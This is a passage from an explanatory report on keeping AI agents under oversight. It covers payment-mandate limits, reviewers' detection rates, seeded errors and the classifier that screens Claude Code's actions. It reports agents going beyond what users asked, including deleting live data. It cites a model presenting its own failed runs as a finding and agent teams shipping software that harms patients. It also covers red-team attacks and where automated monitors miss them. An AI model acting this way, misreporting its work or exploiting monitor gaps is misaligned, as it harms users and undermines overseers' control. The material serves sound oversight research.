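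Version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol added purchases made in the buyer's absence, according to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. Google released that version on 28 April 2026 and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that creates open standards. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that a working group there will review and develop the protocol, so the details may change.

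AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the buyer is buying and goes to the merchant, and a Payment Mandate, which covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle the money. A mandate is *open* while it contains only limits and *closed* once it refers to one exact purchase. A buyer who is present sees the final basket and signs the closed mandates directly, and a hash ties the mandates to that basket. This is much like the clerk's approval of the £140 refund.

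A buyer who plans to be absent signs open mandates instead. AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes a worked example with a cap of $200, a life of one hour and a purchase at $199. Combined with the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*, it runs like this:

1. The buyer asks for a particular pair of trainers. The agent repeats back what it thinks the buyer wants and drafts the limits: this model and size, this merchant, no more than $200.
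2. A *trusted surface*, which is a screen controlled by ordinary software and not by a language model, shows the limits to the buyer. The buyer confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and signs. The signed mandates name the agent's digital key, so no other agent can use them. The buyer then leaves.
3. The agent finds the trainers at $199, and the merchant signs the basket.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that basket and sends them along with the buyer's open ones.
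5. The company that holds the buyer's card details checks the payment against the limits and issues a payment token. The merchant checks the basket, and the payment processor checks that the payment belongs to it.
6. The merchant and the processor send back signed receipts.

A price of $201 would fail at the fifth step. AP2's *Agent Authorization* also requires whoever checks a mandate to treat any limit they do not recognise as failed. If a check fails, the merchant can ask the buyer to approve the exact purchase. For repeat purchases, a buyer can set a frequency, a maximum number and a total budget, such as once a month, up to twelve times, for up to $1,000.

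The rules are this strict because AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every agent as a potential attacker. It assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text takes control of an agent. All the checks have to run in ordinary code. An hour's permission to buy one pair of shoes is much narrower than a rule that allows any Python program forever.

A purchase can pass every check and still be wrong, because software can enforce only limits written in a form it can test. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a buyer who wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. Standard limits cover the number of tickets and the price, but the software can check "near the main stage" only if somebody lists the acceptable seats or defines a new kind of limit. Otherwise, it could approve two tickets far from the stage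 for a total of $950.

The agent also drafts its own limits. If the buyer said $100 and the agent writes $1,000, the mistake will be caught only if the buyer notices it on the screen, and people who approve permission requests without reading them may well approve mandates the same way.

Another gap is that the core AP2 specification sets out no step for cancelling an open mandate early. It instead recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish. A short expiry is enough for an hour's search for shoes, but a buyer who has agreed to twelve monthly purchases needs some other way to stop them, perhaps through the company that holds the card details.

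If a buyer disputes a purchase, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what the buyer and each company saw. Card companies do not routinely exchange this kind of information today. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing a framework to let the parties to a payment see what the consumer authorised.

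### Adding a second person

Organisations require two people to approve some actions, partly to prevent fraud. If one employee enters a bank transfer and another has to release it, a thief needs an accomplice. This safeguard works even if the second person never notices an honest mistake, as long as neither can use the other's log-in.

The other purpose is to catch errors, and here the benefit depends on how independent the second check is. Let *d* be the first reviewer's detection rate and *s* the share of the errors missed by the first reviewer that the second one catches. The share of errors that gets past both is

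(1 − d) × (1 − s).

If one reviewer catches 60% of errors and a second catches 60% of those the first missed, only 16% get through, compared with 40% after one review. But the second reviewer usually catches a smaller share of the missed errors than of errors in general, because the missed ones are harder to spot. If both people read the same misleading summary, the second may catch almost none of them.

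The second review pays for itself if *p* × (1 − *d*) × *s* × *L* is more than its cost. In the earlier example of payments to new suppliers, the error rate is 8%, each error loses €300 and each review costs €2. If *s* is 60%, the second review saves an average of €5.76 per payment. If *s* is 10%, it saves €0.96, which is less than it costs. It breaks even when *s* is about 21%.

Adding a second reviewer can let more errors through, because each reviewer may check less carefully when relying on the other. If each then catches only 35% of errors, 42% get past both, slightly more than one careful reviewer would miss.

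The remedy is to give the two people different work. One can check the invoice against the order while the other calls the supplier, on a number already on file, to confirm the bank details. The second person should record a decision before seeing the first person's, and neither should manage the other. The EU AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches also calls for separate checks.

Automation can also remove one of the two people from a two-person check without anyone deciding to. If a clerk used to enter payments and a manager released them, an AI system may take over the clerk's part. The log still shows two steps, but only one person is involved. The same can happen in software teams when a developer asks an agent for a change and then approves it. A rule against approving one's own work may not prevent this, because the agent's account is listed as the author. The organisation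 should treat whoever instructed the agent as the author and require someone else's approval.

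## Measuring whether reviewers still catch errors

Suppose the shop's clerks look at 10,000 drafts and reject 27. A manager could easily conclude that the AI system is almost never wrong. But if clerks reject only wrong drafts, the share they reject is *p* × *d*, the error rate times the detection rate, and very different pairs of numbers give the same result:

| | Weak system, weak reviewers | Strong system, perfect reviewers |
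|---|---|---|
| Error rate, *p* | 2% | 0.27% |
| Detection rate, *d* | 13.6% | 100% |
| Drafts rejected per 10,000 | 27 | 27 |
| Errors that get through per 10,000 | 173 | 0 |

A clean approval record can mean that the system makes few mistakes or that its reviewers miss most of them. Dropping the approval step would let through the same 27 extra errors in either case. But the manager can't tell from the rejection rate alone whether the system is wrong on one draft in 50 or one in 370.

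A falling rejection rate is just as ambiguous, because the system may have improved or the clerks may have stopped reading. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Someone looking only at their logs could mistake habit or fatigue for growing trust. To tell the two explanations apart, an organisation has to measure *d* itself, for example with seeded errors.

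### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

The detection rate of 13.6% comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

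Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (about 14%) refused the command and 910 approved it, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The test environment could have biased the result in either direction. Testers had no code or data of their own to lose, so they may have read less carefully than a developer would at work. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

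The study covered one kind of task, approving typed commands, and its result may not carry over to a clerk looking at photographs. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the study while announcing that an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, would replace most permission prompts by default. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that constant approval requests wear people out, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about how well the automated check resists hidden instructions.

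People do better when they know what to look for. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on more than 40,000 runs of a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Players were warned about threats and caught about two thirds of them. They missed only 12% of obviously destructive commands but approved one disguised threat 65% of the time, even though the log just above the prompt showed the malicious code. Many players also blocked harmless commands. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. This was a game with self-selected players, so it is weak evidence about any workplace.

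### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to miss an error in two ways. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) traces the distinction to experiments by Skitka and colleagues in 1999. People make *omission errors* when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a clerk overlooks a duplicate claim that the system did not flag. They make *commission errors* when they follow the machine's advice despite evidence against it, as when a clerk accepts "damage confirmed" beside a photograph of an intact kettle.

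Green also describes a field study of London police using live facial recognition. Officers judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Other research he cites found that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output, so a reminder on the clerk's screen is unlikely to be enough.

Anthropic's comparison of early and late prompts is the most direct test of approval fatigue here, although it is unclear who reached the later prompts. Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

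*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model, not a study of people, to show that sending reviewers more cases can make a process less safe because reviewers get tired. Suppose 10 of 200 drafts are wrong, and a risk score ranks 8 of them among the 50 riskiest. A clerk who reviews only those 50 and catches 60% of the errors stops about five. If the clerk reviews all 200 and fatigue lowers the catch rate to 30%, the clerk stops three.

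Reviewers also miss errors because errors are rare, a tendency psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, studies have recorded miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Targets are normally rare in such work. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

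People miss rare targets partly because they report "nothing there" too quickly once they expect that answer, and partly because their attention wanders. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded that wandering attention accounts for most of the missed rare targets.

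Tests of people who approve an AI agent's actions fit this pattern. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without a software background to supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Test | Bad actions among those shown | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 13.6% |
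| Yan's participants, approving each action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| scalex.dev's players | About 34% | About 66% |

The tasks, the people and the warnings differed, so rarity can't explain the whole gap. Still, real reviewers of a good system work in conditions closer to those in the first row. If the shop's error rate falls from 4% to 1% and its clerks, who now seldom see a wrong draft, catch 20% of errors instead of 60%, the errors that get through fall from 16 to 8 per 1,000 drafts. Customers are better off, but the clerks catch 2 errors per 1,000 drafts instead of 24 for the same hours of work.

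### Disagreeing with the wrong recommendations

Reviewers who often overrule an AI system can still be poor at finding its errors. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment on this by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In 2023, the centre recruited 1,411 people in Italy and Germany who hire staff or work in banking. Participants chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan, and earned money according to how one of the applicants they chose had performed in an earlier task.

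About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, but they followed neither very closely. Even when the system gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always accepting the recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. The generic system still shifted choices against Italians and against women, whom the professionals had somewhat favoured when deciding alone.

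The discrimination persisted even though participants often disagreed with the AI. A log of these decisions would show that disagreement, which several policies treat as a sign of meaningful oversight. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. The experiment used small payments and simplified profiles, so its exact percentages may not apply to real hiring.

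*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

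The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One experiment used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
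| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves over the system. If so, an approval step is less likely to help when the system outperforms its reviewers, because they will be worse at judging when to overrule it. But these experiments measured average performance, and a reviewer who slightly lowers the average could still be worth having if they prevent one disaster.

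The same researchers updated the work for generative AI in October 2026 (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *AutoAnalysis*). The update covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The combination did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, although the researchers warn that this is a correlation. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with only small human checks, so some entries may be wrong.

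### Planting known errors

To measure whether airport screeners are paying attention, software adds a false image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was a test. Seeding a queue of AI outputs with known errors tests reviewers in the same way. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists a version of this as an option under the name "mystery shopping".

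The shop can take wrong drafts from its silent run, change the names and dates, and put them in the clerks' normal queue. The payment software must block each test draft even if a clerk approves it. Afterwards the clerk learns that it was a test and what the fault was.

Suppose the shop seeds 100 errors and clerks catch 60. The estimate of *d* is 60%, with a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 4.9 percentage points.

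A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 50% to 70%. To halve its width, the shop would need 400 seeded errors. The test is also too small to rank individual clerks. If ten clerks see ten seeded errors each, a clerk who catches six could have a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%.

The shop can now distinguish between the two explanations of its record. If clerks also rejected 12 real errors among 1,000 drafts, and 12 is about 60% of the total, there were about 20 real errors and about 8 got through. Allowing for the uncertainty in *d* alone, between 5 and 12 got through.

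The shop should also count wrongly rejected drafts. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts disagreed with 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in its ratings and 10% of the correct ratings. If reviewers with those rates checked 1,000 drafts of which 20 were wrong, they would look very diligent because they would reject about 107, but only about 9 of the rejected drafts would be wrong.

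Reviewers can also notice an error without acting on it. The experts in *EduPanel* changed their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI's rating contained a planted error and 17% of cases where it was correct. The shop should therefore count a planted error as caught only if the clerk stops the payment.

### How seeded errors can mislead

The accuracy of the estimate of *d* depends on how closely the planted errors match real ones. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of planted errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off, so choosing different errors could have produced almost any figure in between. A shop that plants only obvious errors, such as a £9,000 refund for a kettle, will not learn how often its clerks catch less obvious ones.

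Omissions are an especially easy type of error to leave out of a test. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewing tools. The seven errors that no tool caught were all deletions from the text. Litvak tested software, not people, but a human reviewer also has nothing on the page to react to when a draft omits a customer's second complaint. Litvak notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. A shop has the same problem with the errors it plants, and can reduce it by drawing most of them from errors its system has made.

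When people disagree about the right decision, planted errors are a poor test because no one can easily show that a reviewer missed one. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of fairness in hiring, where the system's provider may use a statistical measure, while EU non-discrimination law relies more on context and judges' intuition. Planted errors can still test whether reviewers catch clear faults, such as the wrong applicant's file.

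Frequent seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. If 0.3% of real drafts are wrong and the shop seeds errors at a rate of 2%, clerks meet a wrong draft nearly eight times as often as before. They will probably catch a larger share of the errors, for the same reason that people in laboratories catch a larger share of targets when targets are common. The estimate is then accurate only while the seeding continues. Seeding at 0.3% would distort the estimate less, but the shop would need more than 33,000 drafts to place 100 errors.

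Clerks may learn to recognise the seeds. If every planted claim comes from a customer with no order history, clerks will catch those claims and go on missing real errors. The measured *d* then rises while protection stays the same. New kinds of seed can expose this, because detection will drop sharply when the familiar clues disappear. A clerk who finds a real fraud may also assume that it is another test and not report it. Telling clerks at once whether each catch was planted prevents this.

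Seeded errors can also damage clerks' trust in the machine and in their employer. Bainbridge warned that people stop trusting a machine when someone artificially raises its failure rate. Promptly disclosing which errors were seeded helps here too, because clerks can then judge the system by its own mistakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, support seeded errors but point out that they are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge staff. If scores affect pay, clerks have a reason to look for seeds instead of real errors. The shop can tell clerks in advance that it uses seeds and report results only for the team, since 100 seeds are too few to measure individual clerks reliably.

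Organisations can also watch for warning signs that are easier to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs don't measure *d*, since a clerk's reviews may be shorter simply because practice has made the clerk faster.

### Whether approval can make things worse

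Green argues that requirements for human oversight can fail and can also do harm. The 41 policies on government algorithms he surveyed rely on people to correct the algorithms' mistakes, although most research suggests people can't do this reliably. The policies then make flawed systems acceptable. In Wisconsin, for example, the state's highest court let judges use COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk, partly because judges could overrule it. Green cites evidence that judges often overrule such tools in harsher and racially biased ways.

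The promise of oversight also makes the employee who approved an output look responsible when it goes wrong, even though officials chose the system and set the workload. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) repeats both concerns and adds that legal requirements for oversight are difficult to turn into measurements, which makes it hard to test whether oversight meets them.

Green proposes that an agency show evidence that its planned oversight works, and get public approval, before it adopts an algorithm. A measured detection rate would be part of that evidence. He does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. His case is weaker where reviewers know more than the system. He acknowledges an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

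Mitchell and colleagues place more of the blame on design. They argue that current AI agents produce more material than a person can follow, time approval requests around the software's operation, and require users to supervise the agent while doing their own work. They also argue that long use weakens the skills that supervision needs.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could weaken review further. Tired reviewers approve plans that sound confident. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, it learns to write confident plans that are easy to skim, and reviewers then check even less. They predict this loop from related research and do not demonstrate all of it in a working product. The prediction still gives developers a reason not to train on approvals until someone has measured how carefully reviewers gave them.

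### Conditions that improve checking

How well people detect errors can depend on the signs available to them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily found the defect when it made a visible check fail. When the visible checks passed despite the defect, participants often missed it while feeling confident, because they ran general tests that could not have revealed it. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that visible signs of failure were important in prompting effective oversight. Ordinary software could give the shop's clerks such a sign by flagging mismatches between a draft and the order, but only for faults that somebody had thought to check for.

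Research on rare targets is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to improve detection, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, improved detection, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did no better than having two people screen each case. So a shop should not assume that seeding errors to measure *d* will also raise it.

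Incentives can help reviewers catch errors. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same reward, although rarity still affected their search more than reward did. This is a reason for the shop to give clerks credit for errors they find.

Sending people fewer requests does not ensure that they catch more errors. Some of Yan's participants wrote standing rules in advance, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and the share of unwanted actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people asked to approve every action. Yan compared whole designs, so the study does not show which feature caused the difference.

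Reviewers also need to know what happened after they stepped in. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) followed tutors who reviewed large numbers of AI conversations over three months. A better interface could support parts of the work, but the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions made any difference, because nobody told them the outcome. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also asked for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

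The shop can test any of these changes by giving the new arrangement to a randomly chosen half of its clerks and planting the same errors in both queues. With 100 planted errors in each half, a rise in detection from 40% to 60% would stand out clearly, but a rise from 50% to 60% could easily be due to chance. The shop would need about 400 planted errors in each half to be likely to confirm the smaller rise.

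## Using a second AI system as the checker

If reviewers still miss most errors, an organisation can use a second AI system to do the checking instead. An automated check doesn't tire, and it can be cheap enough to use where a person's review would cost more than it saves. In the supplier example, an automated check that cost one cent and caught as many errors as the €2 human review would pay for itself at an error rate of about 0.006%, compared with 1.1% for the human review.

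Anthropic has published a detailed account of one such checker, the "auto mode" of its coding agent Claude Code. In this mode, an automated check handles most of the permission requests that used to go to the user. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another mode.

### What the checker receives and what it blocks

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that many actions never reach the checker. The agent can read and search files without a check because this changes nothing. It can also edit files in the project folder without one, since the user can review the changes later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a *classifier*, here a language model that allows or blocks each one before it happens.

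The classifier receives the user's messages and the exact action the agent wants to take. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain hidden instructions. A separate check scans those pages and files and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

The classifier became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request when Anthropic gave it more information. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it couldn't see the user's messages, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. In the version Anthropic chose, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 4127, the classifier still can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or invented it.

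The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, it considers the same information again, reasoning step by step. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first pass blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%.

More than twenty default rules describe what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside the company, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review on shared systems. The classifier then checks whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

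Anthropic later added "hard denies" for actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. A person who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own hard denies.

After a block, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person to approve actions. If nobody is available to ask, the program stops. False alarms alone should rarely trigger either limit. At a rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce twenty false alarms. Three blocks in a row more likely mean that the agent keeps attempting something forbidden or that the rules don't suit the task.

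### How well auto mode performed

The 1,053 testers in the study caught 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

Those commands were clearly dangerous. An earlier test used 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and the classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. The 52 cases also include only actions that somebody noticed.

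Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of flagged manual ones. Anthropic does not give the number of sessions behind either percentage.

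Flagged sessions are not a random sample, so these percentages can't show which mode causes less harm overall. If people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto-mode sessions, the flagged sessions would include 63 manual and 72 auto-mode sessions with serious harm, even though auto mode has the lower percentage. Auto mode could have more flagged sessions if, for example, a blocked attempt were enough to trigger a flag. People may also choose manual approval for riskier work, which would make auto mode look better than it is. And because the grader was itself a model, it may have missed some of the same harm as the classifier.

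Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

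The 7% miss rate includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, so the rate on new attacks alone may be slightly higher. If the old version also missed 12% of the new attacks, the new version would miss about 7.8% of them. Anthropic does not give the number of attacks. It warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

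Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks that use hidden instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded when Anthropic's latest models ran without auto mode, so the test gives little evidence about what the checker adds. An automated reviewer had a larger effect on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, cutting the share of attacks that succeeded from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

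### The remaining 11%

Willison objects that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the 1,053-person study. If a company's agents attempted 100 such commands a year, then at the study's rates people would let through about 86 and auto mode would let through 11. That is a large improvement, but one of the 11 could still delete the company's main database.

Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause serious harm. This protects the company even when the checker is wrong, because an agent without a password for the live database can't delete it. It also makes the agent less useful for tasks that need that access. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

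### When two checkers miss the same cases

A company might hope to catch the remaining errors by adding another checker. As with two human reviewers, the benefit depends on how far their misses overlap. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 dangerous actions and each of two checkers misses 10% of them:

| How the misses overlap | Missed by the first | Also missed by the second | Share that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
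| Independent | 100 | 10 | 1% |
| Half of the first checker's misses | 100 | 50 | 5% |
| Complete | 100 | 100 | 10% |

With complete overlap, the company pays for two checkers and gets the protection of one.

Even people and software can overlap. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other counts follow from the totals:

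| | Testers refused | Testers approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If testers' misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, instead of 6. Adding the testers' check to auto mode would have reduced the share that got through only from 11.0% to 10.4%. Perhaps the commands that auto mode allowed also looked less dangerous to people.

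Two AI systems may make more of the same mistakes than an AI system and a human checker would, especially if both systems use the same model and receive the same information. A model may also rate its own work too highly, so a shop that used the same model to write and check refund decisions might approve drafts that a different checker would reject.

A more capable checker may still favor its own work. Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this preference and could increase it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). The bias probably matters more when a checker judges the quality of a report than when it applies a rule against deleting a database.

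A second copy of the same model could also repeat the first one's mistakes. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. In an earlier round of tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A checker that read only the finished report might accept that conclusion. Ordinary code that stopped the experiment when too many answers were blank would catch the problem without interpreting the results.

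To reduce overlap, an organisation can use a model from another developer, give the checker different evidence, or write some of the checks in ordinary code. It can then run both checkers on the same seeded errors and count how many get past both. It can't work out this number from their separate detection rates alone.

### Teams of agents that check less

Adding more AI agents can also lead to less checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. Every agent in a team used the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both.

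With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' software had a detection rate for sepsis 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

The coders tended to keep to their own part of the software. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm when they did discover it. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage over the teams shrank from 24 points to 4.

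Naming one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 points. The results were uneven on two of the five models. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification worked most reliably and raised the share by 32 points.

On a second task, building a news recommender, the gaps were smaller, from 3 to 17 points, and the missing checks explained them less well. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and used another Claude model to identify the behaviours in the transcripts. They did not study a checker that has no other work, such as auto mode's classifier. The results are still a reason for a company that runs a chain of agents to give one agent clear responsibility for the final outcome and the power to correct it.

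When one agent delegates work to another in Anthropic's auto mode, the second agent receives the instructions as if they came from the user, so every task looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the handover and checks the second agent's actions again when the work comes back.

### What people still have to do

People have to set the rules. By default, auto mode trusts only the code repository the user is working in, so a company has to list its other trusted systems. The classifier will block ordinary work if the list is too short, and the agent may send confidential data somewhere it shouldn't if the list is too long. The company also decides which actions need a hard deny and which are too serious to leave to the classifier.

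Someone also has to review the exceptions. After the checker blocks the agent three times, that person needs to see the blocked action, the rule that stopped it, and the user's original instruction. If the reviewer usually approves everything so that the agent can continue, the company has returned to the habit of routine approval that auto mode was meant to replace.

Finally, people have to audit the checker. A log of blocked actions includes the checker's catches and false alarms but not its misses, so the auditor also has to examine actions it allowed, for instance by sampling them. Seeded errors are easier to use here than with clerks, because a company can test the classifier on 1,000 known dangerous actions without tiring anyone. If it catches 89%, the margin of error is about two percentage points. The company should repeat the whole test after every update to the agent or the classifier.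 The improved classifier in Apollo's test missed some attacks that the old one had caught, and retesting only the old one's misses would not have revealed this.

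## How much evidence justifies ending approval

Suppose the shop's clerks have reviewed every small refund for several weeks and rejected none, and the shop wants to stop asking them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, but its principle on human oversight does not specify how much evidence is enough. The shop can calculate how many reviews it needs if it first decides what error rate it would tolerate without review and how sure it wants to be that the actual rate is no higher.

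### Counting error-free cases

Let ε be the highest error rate the shop will tolerate, and δ the risk it accepts of promoting a system that is no better than that. If the system is wrong on a share ε of cases, the chance that it gets N cases right in a row is (1 − ε)^N. The shop wants that chance to be no more than δ, so it needs

N = ln δ ÷ ln(1 − ε), rounded up.

With δ at 5%, which gives 95% confidence, the results are:

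| Tolerated error rate, ε | Error-free cases needed, N |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

A quick approximation is 3 ÷ ε.

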